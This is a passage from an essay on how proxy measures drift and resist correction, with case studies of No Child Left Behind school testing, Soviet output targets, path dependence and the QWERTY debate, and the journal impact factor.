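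Every pupil was supposed to be proficient by the 2013–14 school year. Until then, each school had to make "adequate yearly progress", which meant its share of proficient pupils had to reach a minimum that the state raised every few years. The same minimum applied separately to poor pupils, disabled pupils, pupils still learning English and each major racial or ethnic group. A school fell short if any one of these groups did. At least 95% of pupils had to take the test, so a school could not raise its results by keeping weak pupils at home.

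A school that kept missing its target faced heavier penalties:

- After two years, it had to let its pupils transfer to another public school.
- After three, its poor pupils could also get free tutoring from an outside provider.
- After four, it had to accept a change such as new staff or a new curriculum.
- After five, it had to reopen as a charter school, replace most of its staff, submit to a state takeover or reorganise in some other major way.

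Just over half of public schools received aid under Title I, the main federal programme for poor pupils, and the law required these penalties only for those schools.

The target was bound to overtake most schools. Suppose 60% of a school's pupils are proficient at the start and the share rises by 2 points a year, while the state's minimum starts at 40% and rises by 5 points a year, reaching 100% after twelve years. After six years the school is still above the minimum, with 72% against 70%. After seven it has 74% against 75% and fails, even though its results have improved every year.

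By the final year, even an almost perfect school would probably miss the target. If a school tests 200 pupils and each has a 99% chance of being proficient in reading, the chance that all 200 are proficient is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With the same odds in maths, the chance that every pupil is proficient in both subjects is below 2%, treating the results as independent.

The law had an exception called "safe harbor". A group that missed the minimum could still pass if the share of its pupils who were not proficient fell by a tenth. In the example, the school would have to gain 2.8 points in the seventh year but gains only 2. It would not qualify until the eleventh year, after four failures in a row.

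States could also make passing easier, since each chose its own test and its own definition of "proficient". The Washington Times (2011) reported that 60% of Delaware's schools missed their targets in 2010, but only 17% fell short after the state lowered the targets.

### Real gains in maths, doubtful gains in reading

The best evidence about what pupils learned comes from a different test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in every state. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) used NAEP scores to look for the law's effect. About 30 states had introduced similar tests and penalties in the 1990s, so the law changed less for them. If the penalties helped, scores should have risen more in the other states after 2002, relative to each group's earlier trend.

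Dee and Jacob estimated that by 2007 the law had raised the average fourth-grade maths score by 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, which is about a quarter of the gap between black and white pupils in 2000. The gains were larger for Hispanic pupils than for white pupils, and larger for children poor enough to get free school lunches than for others. In eighth-grade maths the average gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. Reading showed no consistent improvement in either grade.

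These gains may not have come from better incentives alone, because the law also led districts to spend about $570 more per pupil, without a matching increase in federal money.

Results looked better on state tests. *Gauging Growth* (Fuller, Wright and colleagues, 2007) compared the two kinds of test in 12 states, using the share of fourth-graders rated proficient on each. The table gives the average yearly change in that share, in percentage points.

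| | State tests | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, before the law | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Reading, after the law | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Maths, before the law | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| Maths, after the law | +2.4 | +2.4 |

In maths, the state tests and NAEP agreed after 2002, which fits Dee and Jacob's finding that pupils really had improved. In reading, the states reported steady progress that did not appear in NAEP scores. This discrepancy began under the states' earlier systems, before No Child Left Behind. Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's reading scores rose by three-quarters of a standard deviation on a state test that had consequences for schools, but did not improve on NAEP. Daniel Koretz, who studied the case, told Education Week (2008) that "the gains in the state test were bogus".

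Some of the excess came from coaching. Teachers learned what kinds of question to expect, and when a state brought in a new test, scores usually dropped and then began to climb again. Some educators cheated. In 2011 Georgia's state investigators reported cheating in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined, including staff correcting pupils' answer sheets.

Schools also narrowed what they taught. Dee and Jacob estimated that schools shifted about 45 minutes a week from science and social studies to English and maths because of the law. Most of the extra time seems to have gone to English, even though the improvement was in maths. Many districts told researchers that they had cut time for art, music or recess, but in a federal survey 90% of elementary teachers reported no change in time for the arts between 2004–05 and 2006–07.

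Some of this may not have been drift. For a ten-year-old who cannot read, an extra reading lesson may well be worth more than a history lesson. It is a clearer case of drift when a school neglects pupils who cannot affect its score. A study of Chicago found that pupils close to the passing mark improved under the law, while the weakest did no better or got worse. Dee and Jacob looked for the same pattern in the national data and did not find it.

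### NAEP as an audit measure

NAEP could expose inflated scores because teachers had almost no reason to prepare for it. Nobody uses it to promote a pupil, judge a teacher or close a school, and the federal statute reproduced on Justia forbids the federal government to use it to reward or sanction any of them. It would also be hard to game, because only a sample of pupils takes it and each answers only some of the questions.

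No Child Left Behind strengthened this check by requiring all 50 states to take part in NAEP every two years. However, *Want to Confirm State Test Scores?* (Olson, 2002) notes that the law did not explicitly require anyone to compare the NAEP results with the states' own.

Koretz made such a comparison for New York. Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards* describes how he used NAEP to estimate how good a pupil had to be to pass the state's test in 2007 and in 2009, and found that passing had become easier. In 2010 the state raised its passing scores, and the share of pupils who passed English fell from 77% to 53%. An audit measure thus led to a correction within about a year, without any change in federal law.

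*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that since 2009 state tests have on average shown about 0.05 standard deviations more progress than NAEP in each two-year period. Over ten years on an unchanged test, that would add up to 0.25 standard deviations, slightly more than the average gain in fourth-grade maths that Dee and Jacob attributed to the law. Officials who looked only at their state's scores could mistake score inflation for a very successful reform. Part of the difference may reflect real learning, since a state test covers what the state's schools teach and NAEP may not.

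NAEP usually tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, so its estimate of a state's two-year change is typically off by about 0.046 standard deviations, nearly as much as the average inflation. It can show that states in general are reporting too much progress, but it often cannot show whether a particular state is, and it gives no results for individual schools.

The two tests work better together. State tests cover almost every pupil, so chance affects their results much less than NAEP's, but they overstate progress. reardon and colleagues used NAEP to estimate and remove the usual overstatement, then weighted the state results by how well they had agreed with NAEP in the past. Combining these adjusted results with NAEP's own result for the state cut the typical error to 0.022, about half the error with NAEP alone. So a good audit measure can make a gamed proxy useful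 again, but only while the audit continues, and the 2025 cuts to NAEP and its agency have made that less certain.

NAEP also does not measure some of the possible losses. Its regular state results cover reading and maths in two grades, so they would not show that pupils had stopped reading novels for pleasure or that a school had dropped music.

### Waivers, refusals and a new law

The share of schools that missed their targets rose to 38% in 2009–10, according to Education Week (2011), and to 48% the following year. Arne Duncan, President Obama's education secretary, had warned that it would be 82%. eSchool News' *Half of schools fail to meet federal standards* (2011) reported shares from 11% in Wisconsin to 89% in Florida. These figures are a poor guide to which state had better schools, because both the tests and the targets varied greatly by state, according to the National Center for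 Education Statistics' *Percentage and number of all public schools not making Adequate Yearly Progress*.

Congress had been due to renew the law in 2007 but could not agree on how to change it. In 2011 the Obama administration began offering states waivers from the 2014 deadline and many of the penalties. More than 40 states eventually got one. In return they had to adopt demanding standards and evaluate teachers partly by their pupils' test results. The waivers freed schools from an impossible target but extended the same proxy, test scores, to individual teachers.

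Washington State lost its waiver in 2014 because its legislature would not require schools to use state test scores in evaluating teachers. The original target then applied again, and almost nine in ten of the state's schools missed it.

Meanwhile, more parents were refusing to let their children take the tests. In New York in 2015, about a fifth of eligible pupils opted out. The 95% rule gave these families unusual leverage, since eleven refusals in a school with 200 pupils to test were enough to break it. Families also risked less than head teachers, who could lose pupils to other schools if they stopped drilling, because a child who missed the state test usually faced no penalty.

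Test refusals were common in the suburbs of Long Island and rare in New York City, and the families who refused were often not the ones whose schools were in most danger. A dozen civil rights groups publicly opposed the movement in May 2015, arguing that without complete results, schools could hide how badly they served black, Hispanic and disabled pupils. An action that weakens a bad use of a measure can also destroy information that other people need.

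It is hard to say how much the refusals influenced Congress, because dissatisfaction was already broad. Teachers' unions, usually allied with the Democrats, objected to penalties based on test scores, and many Republicans objected to federal control of schools. The Education Writers Association's *Key Elements of the Every Student Succeeds Act* notes that both parties were also unhappy with Obama's education policies. The two sides could vote to replace the law without agreeing on what was wrong with it. The replacement, the Every Student Succeeds Act, passed the House 359 to 64 and the Senate 85 to 12, and Obama signed it on December 10, 2015.

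By then the deadline had passed. No state had made all its pupils proficient, according to Education Week's *Every Student Succeeds Act Explainer*.

### What went and what stayed

Education Week's *The Every Student Succeeds Act* (2015) called the new law "in many ways a U-turn". That description is accurate about who decides what happens to a school, but much less accurate about how schools are measured.

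| | No Child Left Behind | Every Student Succeeds Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Yearly in grades 3–8, once in high school | The same |
| Public reporting | Results for each group of pupils | The same |
| Target | All pupils proficient by 2014 | Goals set by each state |
| Schools needing intervention | Any Title I school that kept missing its target | Mainly the lowest-scoring 5% of Title I schools, and high schools where a third or more do not graduate |
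| Consequences | A sequence fixed by federal law | Chosen by states and districts |

States also gained control over teacher evaluation (Klein, 2016, *Making Sure That Schools Measure Up Under ESSA*), so the federal pressure to judge teachers by test scores ended. But states still have to intervene in weak schools. They must set aside 7% of their Title I money to improve their lowest-performing schools (Education Week, 2018) and step in if a school makes no measurable progress under its district (Ballotpedia, *Every Student Succeeds Act*).

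The old rule set a fixed target, so the number of failing schools could grow until nearly everybody had a reason to complain. The new rule singles out about the lowest 5% of Title I schools, however good or bad the schools are. This is much fairer to the average school. But if the remaining tests do harm through their penalties, the harm falls mainly on a small group of schools with pupils from poor families, whose parents tend to have little political influence.

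### Whether the retreat was the mistake

Some people think Congress corrected the wrong thing. They believe the penalties produced the gains in maths by forcing schools to pay attention to children they used to ignore. Hiler and Erickson (2015), in *How the Every Student Succeeds Act Changes No Child Left Behind*, took a middle position when the new law was about to pass. They credited the parts of the old law that Congress was keeping with many of the previous decade's improvements, but thought other parts had done unintended damage or outlived their use.

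Defenders of the old law can cite later test scores. Among the states that reardon and colleagues could compare, NAEP results rose by about 0.04 standard deviations in each two-year period from 2009 to 2013, barely moved until 2017, and fell by 0.018 between 2017 and 2019. They fell by another 0.126 between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools, and had not recovered by 2024.

The new law cannot have started this, because the gains had stopped before Congress passed it and it took full effect only in 2017–18. The waivers are a more plausible cause, since they had relaxed the pressure on most schools by 2013. But in those years states also brought in new standards, many districts were still short of money after the 2008 recession, and children got smartphones.

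Timing alone is weak evidence. Fuller and colleagues found in 2007 that national progress had been faster in the years just before No Child Left Behind than in the years just after. If we blamed the waivers for a decline because it came later, we would also have to blame the original law for that slowdown. Dee and Jacob's method is better because it compares states that the law affected differently. Their results suggest that the defenders are right that the penalties helped younger and poorer children with maths. The results do not show that the 100% target helped, or that the gains would have continued as the target became impossible to meet.

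The United States can still reverse the retreat if it was a mistake, because the tests continue and any state that wants to penalise schools for low scores can use them. But if the mistake was relying on test scores at all, the retreat has only partly corrected it, because every public school still gives the tests and publishes the results.

The problems were known long before Congress changed the law. Researchers had documented Kentucky's inflated scores in 1998, before No Child Left Behind existed, and simple arithmetic could have shown in 2002 that the 100% target was unrealistic. For years the critics could not agree on a replacement. Some wanted fewer tests, some wanted the same tests without federal penalties, and the civil rights groups wanted to keep both the tests and the pressure on schools. The compromise came more than twelve years after the law passed, once schools in nearly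 every district had begun to miss the target, and it removed the parts that few people would still defend.

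## Soviet output targets and the failure of reform from within

In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained publicly that Soviet factories made chandeliers as heavy as they could because the state measured their output in tonnes. He had far more power than any critic of American school testing, but Soviet governments were still trying to get rid of such targets in 1987. The Soviet case is hard to reconcile with the recoverable-cost view, because people at every level knew what was wrong and discussed it openly, yet failed for decades to correct it.

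### Gross output

The Soviet state owned almost all industry. Its planning agency, Gosplan, and the industrial ministries gave each factory a yearly plan, and managers earned large bonuses for meeting it. The goal was a growing supply of goods the country could use. Until 1965 the main proxy was gross output, measured by weight or number for simple products and by total value at official prices for a mixed range of products.

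*The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (Nove, 1958) examined how managers responded to output targets. Steel mills tended to roll sheets too thick when their targets were in tonnes and too thin when they were in square metres. Planners could avoid this by setting targets in roubles, but a product's value included its materials, so managers could meet those targets by using more expensive ones.

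Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clothing factory can cut 10,000 coats a year and its plan requires 900,000 roubles of gross output. It can make a durable coat that needs a lot of sewing, or a simple coat from expensive cloth.

| Roubles per coat | Hard-wearing coat | Expensive-cloth coat |
|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 20 | 80 |
| Value the factory adds | 30 | 20 |
| Price | 50 | 100 |

If the factory makes the hard-wearing coat, it adds 300,000 roubles of value, but its gross output is only 500,000 and it misses the plan. If it switches to the expensive cloth, it adds only 200,000, but gross output rises to 1,000,000 and the manager gets a bonus, while shoppers who wanted a coat for 50 roubles cannot buy one.

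The Soviet national total counted cloth twice, once in the textile mill's output and again in the output of the factory that used it. In a declassified analysis, the CIA named this double counting as one reason official Soviet growth rates were too high, but thought disguised inflation mattered more. Factories charged higher prices for supposedly new products, and statisticians recorded the increase as real growth.

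### The ratchet

Planners seldom knew how much a factory could produce, so they usually took last year's result and added a few per cent. Economists call this a ratchet, because a good result raises the target, which rarely comes down.

Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year, its plan is 100, and next year's plan will be 3% above whatever it makes this year. The manager earns 10 for meeting the plan and another 0.5 for each unit above it. If the factory makes 120 units, the manager earns 20, but the next plan is 123.6, which the factory cannot meet. If it makes only what the plan requires each year, it can meet the plan for seven years, and the manager earns 70 in total.

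Joseph Berliner, an American economist, interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). They described keeping a "safety factor" by understating what their factories could do and asking for more materials than they needed. This was partly sensible, since suppliers often delivered late. Factories also kept more workers than they needed. Harrison notes in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (2002) that officials who suspected this changed the incentives rather than inspecting more closely, because checking how hard people worked would have cost far too much.

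### Twenty-five years of reform

In September 1962 the economist Evsei Liberman proposed in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that planners tell a factory what to deliver and when, and let it decide the rest. Its bonuses would depend on profit as a percentage of its capital. The formula would stay fixed for years, so a good result would no longer lead to a harsher plan. In 1964 the government let two clothing firms try basing their production on orders from shops.

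The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that Liberman's ideas would have made Soviet managers act much like Western entrepreneurs. It also argues that party and state officials stopped the movement because they would have lost power. The first claim seems too generous, because Liberman wanted to keep state ownership and official prices, so a factory could still have raised its profit by making whatever the planners had overpriced.

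The prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, adopted some of these ideas in 1965. Sales and profit replaced gross output as the main indicators, and factories could keep more of their profits to pay bonuses. Goods that nobody would buy no longer counted, but customers took almost anything because of the shortages. A coat's price still included the cost of its cloth, so the expensive coat added more to sales. It also earned more profit, because officials set prices by adding a margin to costs. If the margin is a tenth of the price, the factory makes 10 roubles on the expensive coat and 5 on the hard-wearing one.

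A manager who had earned a profit still could not buy steel without an allocation from the state supply agency. The ministries, which remained responsible for their industries' total output, went back to giving factories output targets. In 1973 Leonid Brezhnev's government tried merging factories into large associations. The Cato Institute observes that these resembled Western conglomerates but did not adopt Western economic principles.

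A decree of July 1979 addressed the problem of materials by introducing "normative net output", which credited a factory with standard amounts for wages and profit on each product and left materials out. The hard-wearing coat would now count for 30 roubles and the expensive one for only 20. But a coat with 15 roubles' worth of pointless extra stitching could count for 45. Officials had to set a standard for every product and depended on the factories to tell them how much labour each one needed. Factories that had once used costly materials therefore had a reason to exaggerate labour instead. Many plans also kept older targets alongside the new one.

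The American economist Gertrude Schroeder called this cycle a "treadmill of reforms" in 1979. Hewett (1984) reported that the government was introducing a new package every five or six years, roughly in step with the five-year plans, and was already testing the next one in five ministries. Hewett added that Western specialists were working just as hard and making as little progress.

Mikhail Gorbachev's enterprise law of 1987 went further by replacing compulsory output plans with "state orders", which were supposed to cover only essential goods, and letting factories decide how to use their remaining capacity. But ministries still had to answer for shortages, and factories welcomed state orders because they came with materials. In 1988 these orders still covered most of industry. Where factories had a choice, they often dropped cheap goods in favour of more expensive ones, much as they had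 under gross output targets.

The law also did harm that the earlier reforms had mostly avoided. Gorbachev expected managers who received fewer orders to work harder for profit, but according to Harrison, effort and output fell. Average pay in the state sector rose by 8.3% in 1988, while output per person rose by 1.3%. Shops could not raise prices to match, so people had more money than there were goods to buy. Harrison's figures suggest that prices would have had to rise by 27% that year to eliminate the queues, up from 19% in 1985.

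### Khanin's figures

Grigorii Khanin, an economist in Siberia, tried to estimate how much the Soviet Union had really produced. He relied heavily on physical evidence, such as quantities of goods and the materials that factories used, and compared the results of several methods. Factories could inflate tonnages too, but a customer who received less steel than the paperwork showed had a reason to object.

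Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published the estimates in the magazine *Novy Mir* in February 1987. Official statistics showed national income growing about 90-fold between 1928 and 1985, while Khanin estimated that it had grown six- or sevenfold. Over 57 years, those totals correspond to annual growth of about 8.2% and 3.3%, so overstating growth by less than five percentage points a year was enough to produce the gap.

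The state statistics office rejected Khanin's estimates. Western economists took them seriously but could not fully check them, because he had published too little of his calculations. Most Western estimates, including the CIA's, showed more growth than Khanin's but far less than the official figures. Harrison, for instance, estimates that output per person rose fivefold between 1928 and 1987, which implies that total output grew perhaps eight- or ninefold. Decades later, Khanin defended his estimates in *Whether soviet economy needs to be protected by the crafty figures?*, arguing that they are consistent with the Soviet victory in the Second World War and the country's successes in the 1950s and 1960s.

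Khanin had begun this work long before the government allowed him to publish it. Soviet leaders had known for decades that factories gamed their targets, but they had no trustworthy public measure of how much this inflated reported growth. Governments have less reason to risk serious reform when they believe the economy is growing quickly.

### Why recognition was not enough

Even with that gap, the Soviet Union met the condition of recognition better than Wells Fargo did. The Communist Party's satirical magazine, *Krokodil*, ran a cartoon of a factory that had met its plan by making one gigantic nail.

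A usable alternative was much harder to find. Sales, profit and net output all depended on values that officials set without independent prices to compare them with. In a market, if shoppers think a coat is not worth 100 roubles, the seller has to cut the price or lose money. A Soviet shop manager who disliked a factory's coats usually had no rival factory to buy from, and nobody could open a new one.

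Planners also could not stop setting output targets. Without markets, they had to make sure somebody produced everything each factory needed. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) repeats Nove's example of expanding the Siberian oil industry. The oilfields need pipe and perhaps a railway, which require steel. Making steel requires ore, coal and probably more machines, which require more steel. The planners could never trace all these effects, but if they had let each pipe factory decide how much to make, the oilfields might have had no pipe. Gross output was a bad measure of a factory's contribution, but planners also used it to help keep the economy supplied.

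Customers had no leverage because they could neither take their business elsewhere nor vote the planners out. Kosygin could order a change of indicator, but he relied on the ministries to carry it out, and a fully successful reform would have left them with little to do.

The transition was also frightening. When the government raised meat and butter prices in 1962, workers in Novocherkassk went on strike, and troops shot and killed more than twenty people. Harrison cites surveys from the Gorbachev years in which most people supported a market economy in principle but did not want free prices, unemployment or rich people. Any government that freed prices would have had to impose losses that most citizens rejected.

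### How the targets fell

Harrison argues that the Soviet economy was stable until shortly before it collapsed. Growth had slowed since the mid-1970s but had not stopped, and a 1983 campaign for stricter discipline at work had some success. On this account, planning depended on a threat to punish people who did not work as ordered. The state had to deliver promised rewards every time, but it seldom had to carry out a threat that everybody believed. Such a threat can therefore keep working after it has become too expensive to enforce.

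Harrison models the rulers' choice during a strike. They can pay a cost q now to punish the strikers and restore normal work, which is then worth f to them each year, less the rewards r they pay for it. If they value each year's gain at a fraction δ of the previous year's, then in the simplest case punishment is worthwhile only if

q < δ(f − r)/(1 − δ)

If, to use invented numbers, f − r is 3 and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 27, so the rulers would break the strike at a cost of 20 but not at a cost of 40. Harrison thinks the costs of control were bound to rise as workers became better educated and more of them moved into services, where their work is harder to check.

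In July 1989 hundreds of thousands of coal miners went on strike over complaints that included a shortage of soap. The government made concessions, where earlier leaders would have punished the strikers, and other workers could now see that the threat of punishment was empty. In Harrison's view the collapse began there, because workers would no longer work as hard for the same rewards and the state lacked the resources to force them. Output began to fall in 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991.

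The end of Soviet planning was only partly a correction. The miners had not gone on strike for a better success indicator, and the state lost the ability to enforce any plan, good or bad. The Russian government made a deliberate correction in January 1992, when it freed most prices, partly because it accepted what critics had been writing about planning for thirty years.

Soviet real incomes fell by a third in four years, according to Harrison, and in the mid-1990s nearly 60 million Russians, two-fifths of the population, lived below the official poverty line, up from 2% in the late 1980s. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, which destroyed most people's savings. These figures probably overstate the loss somewhat, because people were also working less, were not reporting everything they took from their workplaces, and had stopped producing some goods that nobody wanted. But in a later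 survey that Harrison cites, 58% of Russians said they would have preferred the country to stay as it was before Gorbachev took power in 1985.

### Irreversible, or only very slow

Even Soviet leaders who wanted to end the drift failed for 25 years, so it may have been irreversible within the Soviet system, but other communist governments did better. Hungary abolished compulsory output targets for its factories in 1968, although managers kept bargaining with officials over subsidies. In the 1980s China let factories sell whatever they made beyond their quotas at market prices. It kept the quotas roughly fixed, which weakened the ratchet, and the planned share of the economy shrank as the rest grew. The Communist Party stayed in power and output rose. China was poorer and mostly rural, so the Soviet Union might not have been able to copy it, but China's success is strong evidence that a one-party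 state can give up output targets without collapsing.

The Soviet target system eventually ended despite being entrenched, which a supporter of the recoverable-cost view could also cite as evidence, but its end seems to have depended partly on luck. Harrison quotes the economist Vladimir Kontorovich, who called the collapse "the unintended result of a small number of disastrous decisions" and thought that the Soviet system might have survived if an earlier leader, Yuri Andropov, had lived longer. Harrison thinks chance mattered less and expects that rising costs would have ended the system eventually, but does not say when. A Soviet citizen who started work in 1930 and retired in 1975 spent an entire career under the targets, so for that person the drift was permanent by the standard of effective irreversibility.

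The Soviet government also depended on people to do its work. Power stations and steelworks needed coal, so miners could hurt the government by striking. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take power and restore the old order, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. If machines had dug the coal and guarded the streets, as Kulveit and colleagues fear AI may one day do, the government would not have faced strikes or needed soldiers' cooperation. It could have kept its targets for as long as it was willing to tolerate the waste.

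## How early choices make a measure hard to replace

Some measures last for decades without anyone enforcing them, because each user would lose by switching alone. Soviet output targets, by contrast, were backed by a state that could punish factories for ignoring them. Switching alone can be a loss when a measure has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, a college that selects students by a particular exam benefits when other colleges adopt the same exam, because more applicants will have taken it.

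An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present merits. A measure can last a long time without being path dependent. Doctors have used thermometers to check for fever since the nineteenth century, and they would probably use them today whichever hospital had bought the first one, because thermometers work. A measure's survival is path dependent only if a different early history could have left people with a different measure.

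### Arthur's model of adoption

In the best-known model, from economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), two kinds of user arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a lasting choice between two technologies. The model applies equally well to measures. Suppose colleges and employers are choosing which of two exams to rely on. A college gets 10 units of benefit from exam A and 7 from exam B, while an employer gets 7 from A and 10 from B. Each also gains 1 unit for every earlier user of the exam it chooses.

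At first colleges choose A and employers choose B. But if the first four users all happen to be colleges, the next employer gets 7 + 4 = 11 from A and only 10 from B, so it chooses A too. Once A leads by more than 3, everybody chooses it and its lead keeps growing. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 3 ahead.

If each new user is equally likely to be a college or an employer, each exam has a 50% chance of winning, and on average one exam takes a decisive lead after 16 users. Early arrivals matter far more than later ones. If the first two users are colleges, exam A's chance of winning rises to 75%, but two colleges arriving in a row after a hundred users would almost certainly change nothing.

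Without the extra unit for each earlier user, the order in which users choose would not matter. Colleges would keep choosing A and employers B, and each exam would end up with about half the users. Increasing returns do not always produce path dependence, since A would win every time if every user were a college.

The worse exam can also win. Suppose everyone gets 1 more unit from B, so that colleges get 8 from it and employers get 11. Colleges now choose B once it leads by 3, and employers choose A only once it leads by 5, but A still wins three times in eight.

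A small subsidy can decide the outcome early on but not later. In the original example, a payment of just over 3 units would persuade the first college to choose B. Suppose instead that A leads B by 10 users to 6 and then attracts everyone else. After 100 users, the next college would get 104 from A and 13 from B, so the payment would have to exceed 91.

### Why institutions may be more prone to it

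*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applied this reasoning to political institutions. It took four sources of increasing returns from the economic literature, and a national school test has all four. The ministry has already paid the set-up costs, such as writing questions and training markers, and would have to pay them again for a new test. Teachers and officials learn how to use the test and interpret its results. Schools, colleges and employers can coordinate more easily when they all use the same scores. People prepare for the test they expect others to use, which helps make that expectation come true.

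In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994), the economic historian Paul David compared an organisation's information channels and codes, which its people need to work together, to durable capital such as machinery. A hospital that has spent years teaching its staff to record waiting times in a particular way cannot easily use that investment for a different measure.

Pierson thinks politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political* (2008) lists his reasons: people have to act collectively, institutions are densely packed, those with authority can use it to gain more, and politics is complex and opaque. Opacity is particularly important for proxies. A ministry that relied on the wrong test would struggle to learn this from pupils' careers, because by then many other things will have influenced them.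 Authority matters too, because when promotions depend on a measure, the people who did well by it will later decide whether to keep it.

### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that people have greatly exaggerated the danger. They argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the term covers three different situations, which they call degrees:

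- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life, and be no worse off.
- In second-degree path dependence, people later regret a choice, but they could not have known better when they made it, and changing it now would cost more than it is worth.
- In third-degree path dependence, a better option is or was known and worth its cost, but people still fail to take it.

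They accept that the first two are common. Only the third shows that a market has failed, and they think it is rare, because anyone who knows of a worthwhile improvement has a reason to pay for it or to organise it for profit.

They also argue that models like Arthur's leave out the ways people avoid bad outcomes. In the exam example, the hundredth user gains far more than the first, so everyone would rather wait. Arthur excludes waiting by assuming that users must choose when their old equipment wears out. If users could see that B would be better once everybody had it, they might all choose B from the start. And if a company owned B, it could pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones.

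Their main example of the market working is the video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax machines in 1975 and faced almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. When the rival VHS format arrived in 1977, it could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax lost despite its early lead, but most households had not yet bought a recorder when VHS appeared.

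In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version of his model, Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. An employer who prefers measure B but expects everyone else to choose measure A has a good reason to choose A immediately.

The argument about ownership also applies poorly to public measures. A company could sell a better video recorder, but nobody can easily sell a better way of judging schools to the pupils who would benefit from it. In an encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets get locked in to inferior options, but they themselves added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

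Even if third-degree cases are rare, people may still be unable to recover from proxy drift. Suppose a society adopts a measure in good faith, discovers thirty years later that it is harmful, and finds that replacing it would now do more harm than keeping it. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this second-degree path dependence and see no inefficiency in keeping the measure. They could be right, and a supporter of the permanence view could also be right that it is too late for the society to reasonably switch.

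### The QWERTY keyboard

Much of the dispute has been about typewriters. In 1985 David argued that the standard QWERTY keyboard, designed in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars from jamming, had survived even though August Dvorak's later layout was much better. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew how to use them. David repeated a wartime US Navy study's claim that retraining a typist on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

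*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy study with an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts, as they described in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The study had measured the two groups of typists differently, which made the QWERTY group's progress look smaller. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, had run the study himself, according to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboards for the US government.

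In Strong's experiment, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new keyboard as they had on their old one. After that, they improved more slowly than ten typists who received extra training on QWERTY.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, defended David and Arthur. He pointed out that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis had found that Dvorak typists were 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. In a competitive market, even a slightly better product should win unless something blocks it. Kay also concluded that QWERTY was close to the best available solution to the jamming problem in 1873. If so, people still use the keyboard even though the problem it was designed to solve is gone.

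But a small advantage may not justify the time it takes to switch. If a typist spends 100 hours retraining and ends up 5% faster, it takes about 2,100 hours of typing to recover that time. If the gain is 2.3%, it takes about 4,400. A full-time typist might eventually benefit, but most people who write emails would not. QWERTY therefore probably did become entrenched, as David said, but the evidence that this does much harm is weak. That makes QWERTY a poor basis for predicting that people will be unable to leave a seriously harmful measure.

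### The journal impact factor

The impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a scientific journal, is a closer test. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations that its articles from 2023 and 2024 received in 2025, divided by the number of those articles. If it published 200 articles and they received 1,000 citations, its impact factor is 5. This average is a poor guide to any one article. If ten of the 200 articles received 60 citations each, the other 190 averaged only about two.

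Impact factors first appeared in the *Journal Citation Reports* in 1975, according to KTU Library's *Clarivate Analytics Journal Metrics for 2025 and a Webinar* (2026). Universities and funders later began using them as a proxy for the quality of the researchers who published in the journals. In 2012 a group of scientists and editors drew up the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) to ask institutions not to use journal metrics to judge individual articles or to decide whom to hire, promote or fund.

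Fourteen years later the impact factor is still widely used. Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026) announced new figures for 22,643 journals that June, and publishers such as the Royal Society of Chemistry advertised their results. DORA never asked anyone to stop measuring journals, so this alone does not mean it has failed. Clarivate, which calculates the impact factor, also says it should be used only for journals. In 张's interview *南迪塔·夸德里：科研评价改革，需警惕不正当激励* (2026), Nandita Quaderi, who edits the company's Web of Science database, said that people misuse the impact factor because it is so simple.

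The misuse has not ended, though. *From interdependent movements to shared action* (Shawrav, 2026) lists overreliance on journal prestige among the well-documented problems of research assessment. *Supporting reform on research assessment* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) reports that the US National Institutes of Health asked for advice in June 2026 on changing researchers' incentives, because measures of success still depend heavily on publication and citation counts.

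All four of Pierson's sources of increasing returns seem to apply to journal prestige. Databases already supply the numbers, and researchers know which ones count as high. Young scientists often apply for jobs in several countries, so they publish in journals that they expect any hiring committee to respect. A university that ignores journal prestige in its own decisions may therefore leave its junior staff worse off when they apply for jobs elsewhere.

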